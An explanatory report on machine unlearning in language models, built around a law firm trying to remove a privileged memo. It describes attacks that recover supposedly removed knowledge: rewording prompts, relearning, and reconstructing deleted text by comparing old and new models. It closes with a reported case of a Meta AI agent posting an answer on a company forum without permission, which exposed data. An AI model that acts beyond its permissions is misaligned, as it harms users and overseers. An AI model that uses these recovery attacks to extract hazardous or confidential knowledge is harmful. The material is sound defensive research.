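Pr[*X* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*Y* ∈ *S*] + δ

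Pr[*Y* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*X* ∈ *S*] + δ

Pr[*X* ∈ *S*] is the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set *S*. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

Suppose *S* contains every model that correctly completes a certain sentence from the memo, and a retrained model would have a 1% chance of being in *S* through lucky guessing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned model's chance is at most about 1.106%. With ε = 5, the limit is 148%, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 100%. A vendor's promise of "certified" unlearning therefore guarantees very little unless it states ε and δ.

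The second inequality rules out forgetting too much. If almost every retrained model would answer ordinary questions about coatings, an unlearned model that refuses to discuss coatings fails the test.

Even when the unlearned weights are close to the retrained ones, they can still reveal that a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training data. A method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was there.

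Their own method meets the (ε, δ) standard for simple linear models. It calculates roughly where the weights would have ended up without the record and moves them there in one step. The developer must add random noise during the original training to hide the remaining error. The calculation needs a table with an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) extends certified unlearning to nonconvex functions, the harder class that includes neural networks. But Bogen and colleagues report that nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for models that sort inputs into categories, and that these methods don't transfer easily to models that generate text.

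### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues make exact unlearning cheaper by planning for it before training. They call their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated.

Suppose the firm has 100,000 documents. It divides them at random into 20 shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each shard alone. To answer a question, it runs all 20 models and combines their results, by majority vote if they are choosing among labels or by averaging their probabilities. If the memo is in shard 7, only the seventh model was trained on it. The firm deletes the memo and retrains that model on that shard's remaining 4,999 documents, about a twentieth of the data, leaving the other 19 models as they are.

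Slicing can reduce retraining further. The firm divides each shard into, say, 50 slices of 100 documents. It trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on up to all 50, saving the weights after each stage. To remove a document, it goes back to the last save before that document's slice was added and retrains from there. The firm repeats about 4% of the shard's training if the memo was in the final slice, and all of it if the memo was in the first. For a document in a random slice, the average is about two thirds, assuming equal numbers of passes at each stage. A firm that can guess which files it may have to withdraw, such as those from live disputes, should therefore put them in the last slices of a few shards.

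These savings shrink quickly when several documents contain the secret. If the memo and ten emails quoting it are randomly distributed across the 20 shards, they will affect between eight and nine shards on average, so the firm will have to retrain on more than 40% of its data.

Splitting the data can also make the models less accurate, since each learns from only a small part of it. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards and 50 slices on three classification tasks. Unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points,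 which is encouraging for a firm that fine-tunes an existing model. But the firm's models would generate text rather than choose labels, and the firm would have to run 20 of them for every token unless they shared most of their weights.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exact removal holds only if people choose their deletion requests without regard to what the trained models do. A client who asks for the memo's removal because the model has just quoted it breaks that condition. Retraining still excludes the memo, but the choice of what to delete may now depend on how the files happened to be split, so the distribution of possible retrained models may differ slightly from the one fresh training would give. The paper proves a guarantee for such requests under a modified scheme that draws each shard independently of the others.

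SISA can't help a firm that has already trained a single model on all its data. That firm must retrain the model or use a method that alters the finished one.

### Gradient ascent

Most methods for removing information from large language models adjust the trained weights with a little extra training. They differ mainly in the loss, the number that training is designed to minimize.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Since this alone damages the model, developers usually combine it with normal training on the retain set:

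*L* = E_F[log π_θ(*y*|*x*)] − λ · E_R[log π_θ(*y*|*x*)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to the text *y* after the prompt *x*. E_F means an average over the forget set and E_R an average over the retain set. The first term falls as the memo's text becomes less probable, so reducing the loss makes the model less likely to reproduce it. The second term has a minus sign, so it falls as the retained text becomes more probable, which helps preserve what the model should still know. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

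*TOFU* (2024), a test of unlearning that uses invented authors, calls this combination gradient difference. It also describes a variant that replaces the second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

The first term has no minimum. Reducing the probability of a passage from one in a hundred to one in a million lowers the term by 9.2, and reducing it further to one in ten billion lowers the term by another 9.2, although the model was already very unlikely to produce the passage. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the changes have stopped being useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses its general abilities and produces gibberish. A developer can stop training early, but the right time to stop varies from case to case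 and is hard to predict.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow this collapse. They adapted a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and does without preferred ones:

*L* = (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + (π_θ(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))^β)]

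The symbol π_ref is the original model's probability for the same text, so the fraction measures how far unlearning has progressed. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the memo becomes less probable. Adding 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a minimum of zero, which the gradient ascent loss lacks. The positive number β (beta) controls how soon training slows, and as β approaches zero, NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

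The easing off happens separately for each passage. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies the push by

*W* = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and *W* is 1. With β = 1, once a passage has become a hundred times less probable, *W* is about 0.02 and the passage has almost stopped affecting the weights. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves them only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Developers usually add the same retain term, which improved both forgetting and general performance in the paper's tests, up to a point.

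A model trained with negative preference optimization (NPO) and a retain term tends to give fluent but wrong answers to questions about the forget set. Wrong answers are harmless when the forget set is about invented authors, but they could mislead a law firm. If the firm's model had been trained to forget that an employee's illness delayed a delivery, it might name a different illness or blame a different employee. The firm would then need to tell its lawyers not to ask the model about that dispute.

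### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to remove knowledge that could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The other two methods change the probability of particular text, while RMU interferes with the model's internal processing of a subject. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU chooses one layer and uses this loss, in the form given by Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*:

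*L* = E_F‖*h*_θ(*x*) − *c**u*‖² + α · E_R‖*h*_θ(*x*) − *h*_0(*x*)‖²

In this formula, *h*_θ(*x*) is the chosen layer's activations when the model being changed processes the text *x*, and *h*_0(*x*) is the same layer's activations in the original model. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The list *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far to push the activations along it.

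The first term is small when text from the forget set produces activations close to *cu*. Because *cu* is unrelated to the text's meaning, later layers then receive little useful information about the text. Huu-Tien and colleagues argue that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token and so leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The second term is small when retained text produces the same activations as before, and α (alpha) sets the weight of this term.

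RMU can fail if *c* is poorly chosen. If the activations at the chosen layer are already larger than *c*, the first term doesn't settle at a low value, which is why RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Huu-Tien and colleagues therefore set *c* according to the size of the activations. Researchers still use RMU as a point of comparison, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

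Unlearning can also damage knowledge related to what is being removed. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, RMU preserved general biology but greatly reduced knowledge of ordinary virology. The researchers had used Wikipedia text as the retain set, partly because the model could relearn the unwanted knowledge from material too close to the forget set. The firm would face the same choice. If its retain set contains nothing about coatings, the model may become useless for other coating disputes, but if it contains the rest of the manufacturer's files, the model may relearn what the memo said.

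### Do these methods remove anything?

Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods by intention. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove information from the weights, and RMU as an attempt to suppress its effects. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that guarantee a model nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. RMU changes only three layers, and *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the method, says it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

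For someone protecting a secret, what a removal method guarantees matters more than what it is intended to do. None of the three loss formulas refers to a retrained model, so the procedure doesn't steer the weights towards one. The result might still resemble a retrained model, but only a test can show whether it does.

### Removal, suppression and the law

Bogen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies even to perfect retraining. People use "unlearning" to mean removing data from training, keeping information out of a model's output, or complying with a law, and achieving one of these doesn't ensure the others.

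Removing data from a model's training set can leave its output much the same. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, which excluded Disney's own images of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce recognisable pictures of him because he appeared in people's holiday photographs. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records that still reveals that person's state of health, because it has learned from similar people and the user's question supplies the remaining details.

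In the firm's case, a model retrained without the memo might still be able to identify the employee who was ill by combining a shift rota, an apology for a late delivery and an insurance form from the remaining training data. The retraining would still be exact unlearning of the memo, because the definition covers only the influence of the forget set, not what the model can infer from other files. If a copy of the memo remains in the retrieval store, the system may also put it in the prompt, and the model can then use it as if no unlearning had taken place.

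Suppression has the opposite weakness. A model that always declines to discuss the employee may protect that person very well while its weights still hold the memo. Yoon and colleagues add that such a model could score perfectly on a test that counts disclosures, even though a retrained model would answer some of the same questions.

The law may require removing information from a model, suppressing it in outputs, or both. If someone objects that a company trained on their data without consent, Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may not address the objection, while later inferences from properly obtained data may be acceptable. In a 2019 case about Google's search results, however, the EU's Court of Justice focused on whether people could find the information and did not necessarily require deleting it from underlying storage.

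Suppression may therefore be enough for some aims, as Bogen and colleagues themselves accept. They think the people involved often care mainly about output, and that a court or regulator might be satisfied with reasonable efforts even if the results are imperfect. Ren and colleagues similarly say that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while blocking harmful knowledge may require only control of the output.

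Suppression together with an output filter could be a sensible choice if the firm only wants to stop its agent from repeating the memo and nobody outside the firm can run the model. It would be a poor choice if the firm planned to give the model to another office or a software supplier, because the recipient could run it without the filter. Suppression would also not fulfill a promise to the manufacturer to destroy every copy. Neither approach would restore privilege in the copy that opposing counsel received, although a record of the work might help show that the firm tried to correct its mistake.

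### What the firm has to find out first

All of these methods start from a forget set, which somebody has to compile. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists deciding what to erase as an open problem. "Forget the memo" is a fairly clear instruction, but "forget the weak points of the defence" is not. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. The firm would have to decide whether its model may still know that the manufacturer repeated its coating tests, or that it replaced an expert witness.

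The firm then has to find the texts that contained the secret. Besides the memo, these might include earlier drafts, emails that quote it, notes of a meeting about it and AI-written summaries. A search for the memo's wording will find copies but miss paraphrases. Bogen and colleagues warn that the tools for finding such material are imperfect and that there is no obvious rule for what to include. They ask whether a request to delete photographs of someone covers those in which the person is only in the background. The same question arises with a 40-page letter that has one sentence about the coating, since removing the whole letter would also remove 39 pages that the firm may want the model to learn from.

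Knowing which models learned from those texts is just as important. The firm's fine-tuned model did, but colleagues may also have built a newer version on top of it or used its answers to train a smaller model. Backups and copies saved partway through training may also contain the memo's influence. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking these dependencies, because tests on one model can't show that information is gone from the surrounding system's memory, tools and other external stores, or that later updates won't bring it back.

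For each model, the firm needs a list of the training files and their versions, the training settings, and a copy saved before the model was trained on the memo. These records let it retrain the model and prove what it did. If they are missing, it may have to apply gradient ascent, NPO or RMU to a model whose history it doesn't know.

Those three methods also require someone to feed the forget set to the model. If an outside company does the work, the firm must send it the memo and every document that repeats the secret, and should sign a confidentiality agreement with it beforehand. For retraining, the firm only has to leave those documents out of the training data. Whichever method it uses, the firm should first remove them from the folder that supplies its regular fine-tuning, or the next update will train the model on the memo again.

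## Tests of whether unlearned information is gone

Suppose the law firm applies one of these methods to its fine-tuned model, then asks about the weak points of the defence and gets a useless answer. The model may have lost the information, or it may still contain the information but no longer give it in reply to that question. Researchers try to find out which by rewording the question, examining the model's internal states and training it further.

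### The usual test

In most experiments, researchers train a model on a set of texts, apply an unlearning method to some of them (the "forget set"), and measure how much of the forget set the model retains and how well it does on everything else. Because they control the training, they can also build a comparison model trained without the forget set.

TOFU has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. MUSE, another common benchmark, uses real text from BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. It measures whether the model can still continue a passage word for word and whether it still knows what the passage said. It also tests larger forget sets and several removals in a row. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) used 889 of MUSE's news articles as the forget set and 1,777 as the retain set.

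### Why a good score is weak evidence

A model can get a perfect score for forgetting even if unlearning has ruined it. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning That Lasts* that a model unlearned by gradient ascent answered none of the test questions, whether they covered information it was meant to forget or information it was meant to keep.

Researchers combine forgetting and usefulness into one score, but this can reward a model for forgetting too much. When the BLADE method removed 1% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, it scored 0.808 on such a measure, while a model retrained without those authors scored 0.655. The two models were about equally useful, and BLADE's scored higher because it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.2%. The retrained model gave them 16.6%, because some are easy to guess. A model that avoids the right answers so strongly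 doesn't behave as if it had never seen them, and the avoidance might help somebody work out what the developer removed.

Benchmarks' scoring methods also cause errors. Many use ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of the expected answer appear in the reply in the same order. Suppose the expected answer is "An employee's illness delayed the March delivery". The reply "Somebody at the plant fell ill" reveals the secret but shares almost no words with it, so it looks like successful forgetting. "An employee's strike delayed the March delivery" is wrong but matches six of the seven words. Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with people's judgments on 360 questions and found poor agreement. A language model judge agreed with people much better.

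Many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Most tests ask each question in only one way.

### Rephrased questions

Singh and colleagues built a stricter test from 100 questions about five minor historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. The answers are names, dates and places, so guessing rarely works. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings, both alone and after examples of other questions and answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time.

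This raised measured knowledge by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% after unlearning. The original model's rise shows that unlearning doesn't explain the whole effect, since a model can answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. Some methods barely worked under this kind of test. On a benchmark about famous people, the original model answered 78.6% of the questions in at least one form. A model trained to reply "I don't know" still answered 74.8%, and one unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO) answered 50.4%.

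Jang, Hossain and colleagues got more reassuring results in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025). They tested eight methods with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. They reworded the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms and added irrelevant text. Only one method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), failed badly. Its model scored around 30% on average, but 57.3% when irrelevant text in another language came before the question. The original model scored 66.5%, so adding this text restored more than three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

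The other seven methods largely withstood the rewording. Three of them, including representation misdirection (RMU), kept the model's general abilities close to their original level. The remaining four reduced those abilities, so their models may have withstood the rewording partly because they had become worse at answering any question.

Jang and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each kind of rewording, so a fact that came out in only one wording had little effect on any single score. Singh and colleagues counted such a fact as still known. Their stricter count is better suited to protecting a secret, because an opponent can keep rewording a question and needs only one correct answer.

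Models that process images have similar problems. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model forget the faces of three out of ten celebrities. They then gave the model related hints or trained it further, and concluded that many methods had hidden the knowledge without fully removing it.

### Traces inside the model

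A tester with access to the weights can look for information that never appears in an answer. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to tell whether a text from the TOFU benchmark belonged to the forget set. They measured how much of the original model's information about forget-set membership was also available in the unlearned model. The maximum, one bit, would mean the unlearned model had kept all of it.

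The table gives their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Forget quality is TOFU's measure of how closely a model's output resembles a retrained model's, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Forget quality | Bits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
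| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

NPO and RMU have almost the same forget quality, but NPO left three times as much information behind. The methods ranked in the same order on a Gemma and a Qwen model. The probes did not work on the retrained model, so they were not merely detecting that the forgotten authors' texts looked different from the others.

These probes detect whether the model was trained on a text, not what the text said. Someone who used one on the law firm's model would already need the memo, and would learn only that the firm had trained on it. Still, when more information remained, further training tended to reverse unlearning more successfully. Across models and methods, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

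Goel and colleagues also used the probes as a safeguard, making the system decline questions that the probes linked to the forget set in both the old and the new model. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 but slightly reduced the model's usefulness. The safeguard requires running the old model alongside the new one, so the owner has to keep a copy that still contains the secret.

Jang and colleagues likewise found that probes recovered nothing meaningful after RMU. RMU looks like one of the better methods when tested with questions and probes, but it does much worse when someone trains the model again.

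### Relearning

A relearning test has to avoid teaching the model the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger split the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible. They unlearned both parts, retrained the model on one, and tested it on the other. If its scores on that other part rise, the information must have been in the weights all along. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods.

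Xiao and colleagues repeated this design with newer methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They used 80% of each forget set for relearning and 20% for testing. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks and hazardous biology.

| Method | Cyber, after unlearning | Cyber, after relearning | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
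| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Relearning restored about 26 of the 28.9 percentage points of accuracy that RMU had removed on the cyber questions. Information may therefore remain in a model even when probes don't find it.

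Relearning can also happen by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on harmless material restored what a model had supposedly forgotten. In one, general descriptions of *Harry Potter* characters brought back a passage from a novel. This matters to the law firm because it regularly fine-tunes its model on ordinary files that nobody would think of as an attack.

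#### Shared sentence patterns

Training a model on harmless text can restore unlearned information, and Yoon and colleagues found that this depends less on the text's subject than researchers had assumed. In an influential earlier benchmark, models were trained for longer on the more relevant texts. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and recorded the highest recovery at any step, most of the difference between relevant and irrelevant texts disappeared. In the *Harry Potter* test, even meaningless placeholder text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

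The researchers suspected that sentence structure mattered more, and tested this on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. After making the model forget ten authors, they tested whether further training would lead it to give those authors' full names again. One set of training data contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions.

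With all three unlearning methods tested, training on similarly worded questions about other people restored more of the forgotten names than training on further questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the further questions about the same authors restored no names, while the similarly worded questions restored them within a few steps.

The wording of the answers helps explain why further training brought back the unlearned names. In "The full name of the author is...", most of the words are the same for every author. Unlearning mainly made those shared words less likely and suppressed the names much less. Once further training made the shared words likely again, the model produced the name too.

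A simple remedy is to reword the forget set before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o write the questions in many forms, so that no single pattern could absorb most of the change. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded set, none of the names came back. The model also forgot sooner, so unlearning did less damage. Its average score on the retain set was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions, though both scores are too low for the model to be useful.

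Legal documents follow patterns even more closely than TOFU does. If the firm unlearns a memo with the usual heading and order of issues, the next hundred memos could restore the pattern and some of the content with it. The experiment didn't test documents like these, but rewording the memo before unlearning would take the firm little effort.

#### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most from one text to another. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change in the minor components.

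Their simplified mathematical model gives the share of a change that relearning reverses as roughly

1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the variation along a component, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c*σ²*T* is 3 for a dominant component, so that relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variation, the same training reverses only 3%.

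Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) ignores the dominant components when it calculates what to change. Adding it to RMU lowered accuracy on the cyber questions after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. MCU helped far more when combined with MLP Breaking, which alters the output of certain parts of each layer, and CIR, which filters shared directions out of the weight updates. With all three, the model scored 31.6% on cyber questions and 26.4% on biology after relearning, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its general knowledge barely changed.

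To check whether the choice of components mattered, Xiao and colleagues also tried ignoring the same number of randomly chosen ones. Accuracy on the cyber questions after relearning was then 37.6%, no better than without MCU.

The two studies' explanations are compatible. Dominant components capture what many texts have in common, including any repeated sentence pattern. In both accounts, unlearning goes wrong because it changes what the texts it targets share and leaves too much of what is specific to each.

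### Methods that hold up better

Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set while keeping its other predictions the same. The pressure on the model to change builds gradually, which avoids much of the early damage that other methods do. The unlearning held up well when they trained the model further, even though the method sounds like mere suppression. The table shows how many of the 100 historical questions a 3-billion-weight Llama model could answer in at least one wording.

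| Method, with 400 unlearning steps | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The length of unlearning mattered. With the usual 200 steps, the JensUn model could answer 23 questions after training on the retain set.

In a harder test, they trained the JensUn model on the forgotten questions for two of the five topics. After 200 steps, it could answer 3 of the 60 questions on the other three topics, and after 1,000 it could answer 9. The original model had answered 76% of all the questions correctly. If its correct answers were spread evenly over the topics, it could answer about 46 of those 60, so relearning restored up to a fifth of them. That is far lower than the recovery rates Deeb and Roger found, though the two tests used different facts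 and models.

JensUn did less well on the famous people, where the forget set consisted of whole passages. After unlearning ten people, the model could still answer 6.1% of the direct questions and 16.3% of the fill-in-the-blank ones. With twenty people, those figures rose to 16.9% and 20.4%.

BLADE removes more than most methods at first. It repairs any damage to the retain set before each forgetting step, and stops applying that step to a token once the model is uncertain enough about it. On the *Harry Potter* part of MUSE, its model produced no memorized passages and scored 8.9% on knowledge of the forgotten text, compared with 30.3% for a retrained model. On the news articles, BLADE's combined score stayed above 0.52 through four successive removals. Another method scored slightly higher than BLADE after the first removal, at 0.58, but fell to 0.02 after the second. This difference matters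 to a firm with many clients, which is unlikely to receive only one removal request.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that BLADE weakens when somebody trains the model on the original forget set. This is less of a concern because a person who has the whole forget set already has the secret. The worrying case is somebody who has only part of it, such as an opponent with one page of the memo. Deeb and Roger's design comes closer to testing that case.

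BLADE also keeps its changes in a detachable add-on module, so anyone who has the model and the module as separate files can undo the unlearning. Its creators present the detachable design as a convenience.

### When deletion reveals what was deleted

Developers often keep the old version of a model after unlearning to check the result or go back if something breaks. *TRACE* (2026) shows that someone with both versions may be able to reconstruct the deleted text without knowing anything about it beforehand.

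The model from before unlearning contains the deleted text, but it contains so much else that an attacker wouldn't know what to look for. Comparing it with the unlearned model narrows the search. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and in most of the models tested, unlearning changed the lists only for tokens that occurred in the deleted text. The attack uses those tokens to build sentences that are likely under the old model but not under the new one.

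The main experiments deleted eight passages at a time. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MUSE's news text, the attack recovered 92.5% to 96.25% of the passages word for word, depending on the unlearning method. It recovered only 13.75% to 37.5% when it ranked the candidate sentences by the old model's predictions alone. Much of the disclosure therefore came from how unlearning had changed the model's predictions. When the developers deleted 128 passages together, the attack still recovered about 74% of them.

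An attacker without the weights can do some of this if the provider offers both versions and reveals the probability of each token. In a test on a much smaller model, this attack recovered 55% of passages, compared with 76% using the weights. Both rates depended heavily on how well the model had memorized the text, falling to 27.5% and 51% when it was trained on the data four times instead of five.

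The defences helped only partly. Adding random noise during unlearning made the reconstructions much less accurate, but it also weakened the unlearning. Further training on the retain set had some effect, and compressing the new model had almost no effect. Removing half of the new model's weights made the attack less accurate, but it partly undid the unlearning by making the deleted text much more predictable to the model.

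Retraining without the deleted text protected it much better, though *TRACE* could still reconstruct a small fraction exactly. Wu and colleagues had already raised the problem of extraction after exact unlearning in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025). Given the opening words of the deleted text, their attack uses the difference between the old and new models' predictions to recover the rest, so even exact unlearning can't protect the text if the old model is still available.

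The firm should therefore delete the version that learned the memo, if it is allowed to. It may have to keep that version as evidence during the lawsuit, in which case it should store the old version separately from the new one and give as few people as possible access to both. An outside auditor who compares the two, as Goel and colleagues propose, would be one of those people.

### How far these tests resemble a real leak

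The models in these experiments have between about 1 billion and 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models. In the *TRACE* experiments, larger models were generally easier to attack because they memorized more. Singh and colleagues see no reason why their results shouldn't hold for larger models, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

Invented facts also make unlearning easier. Nothing else in a model's training data mentions TOFU's fictional writers, so removing them disturbs little and leaves few clues. The partner's memo concerns a real company, whose products, staff and disputes appear throughout the firm's files. The news part of MUSE is a better comparison because its forgotten and retained articles come from the same source. On a scale where 1 means identical word use, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.957 between the two sets,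 compared with 0.172 for the smallest TOFU test. BLADE's model still scored 54.5% on knowledge of the forgotten news articles, while a retrained model scored 32.4%. The firm should expect results more like these than like the excellent ones on TOFU.

Laboratory researchers also know exactly what the model has to forget. But the firm's forget set may be incomplete, so tests built from it could miss what the model learned from the omitted documents.

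A real leak can be easier to contain than a simulated one in one respect. Researchers usually train their models on the forget set several times so that there is something to remove, but a large model trained on the memo only once, among billions of other documents, may never have memorized it. The firm should test whether the model memorized the memo before paying for unlearning.

If the firm's fine-tuned model has learned the memo, the firm should repeat the fine-tuning without it, since retraining left almost no trace of the removed data in Goel and colleagues' test. It should still test the retrained model with questions worded in many ways, because the answers may reveal a document that the firm forgot to exclude.

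A company that can't afford to retrain its model needs several tests to check whether unlearning worked. Rewording the questions catches poor suppression, probes of the model's internal activations can find traces that don't appear in its answers, and training the model again on part of the data it was meant to forget can bring out information that both other tests missed. Any of these tests can show that unlearning failed, but none can prove that it worked, because someone may later find a wording or an attack that recovers the information.

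### Models that anyone can download

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who has the weights. When a company offers a model only through an interface, outsiders can send it questions but can't inspect or change it. The company can also put a filter in front of the model, withhold token probabilities and withdraw the old version when it releases the new one. In that case, suppression that still works when questions are reworded may be good enough.

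A service that lets customers fine-tune the model is riskier. The company could reject training data that mentions the forgotten subject, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless-looking data with a similar sentence structure would be much harder to spot. Refusing all such data would turn away many honest customers.

A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. It can remove the file from its website and ask known hosts to do the same, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it, and the company may not know who they are. Unlearning would not change their copies. If the company releases a corrected version, anyone who kept the old one has both of the models that the comparison attack requires. People who have only the corrected version can still try to reverse the unlearning, and Xiao and colleagues warn that this often takes very little training.

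A firm should not publish a model that it has trained on confidential files, even after unlearning. If it already has, it should assume that somebody could extract whatever the model memorized.

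## Leaks from deployed systems and what was done about them

In the best-documented leaks of 2025 and 2026, information got out through chat answers, forum posts, screenshots and shared links, not through anyone extracting text from a model's weights. The owners' options depended mostly on who had been able to access the information and for how long.

### Copilot and confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and files. Companies can set it to skip anything labelled "Confidential". In early 2026 a coding error made Copilot ignore that setting in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and it summarised labelled emails for the people who had written them.

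According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers noticed the problem before Microsoft did and reported it on January 21. Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3, and a fix was reaching customers by February 10. The error therefore lasted at least about three weeks. It may have lasted much longer, since Microsoft had not said whether a recent change had caused it or whether it had always been there.

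It is debatable whether anything leaked. Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement that GMX reproduced, that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because Copilot took the emails from the user's own folders. But as ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* points out, the labels were meant to keep the emails away from the AI system. If a protective order had barred a lawyer from giving the other side's documents to Copilot, the lawyer could have broken it by asking Copilot a question while a draft quoting those documents was in their folders.

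Microsoft's fix stopped new summaries, but its statement did not mention the ones Copilot had already written. Those may still be in chat histories or in documents that people pasted them into.

After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the setting by sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Copilot can therefore reveal that a confidential email exists even when the setting works. The test takes a few minutes, and a company could repeat it in every mail folder after each software update.

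### Two hours at Meta

The Copilot error showed people their own emails. In March 2026, a leak at Meta gave employees access to company and user data they had no permission to see.

An engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent was supposed to answer the engineer privately, but it posted its answer on the forum without asking. The unauthorised access that followed lasted almost two hours, and Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

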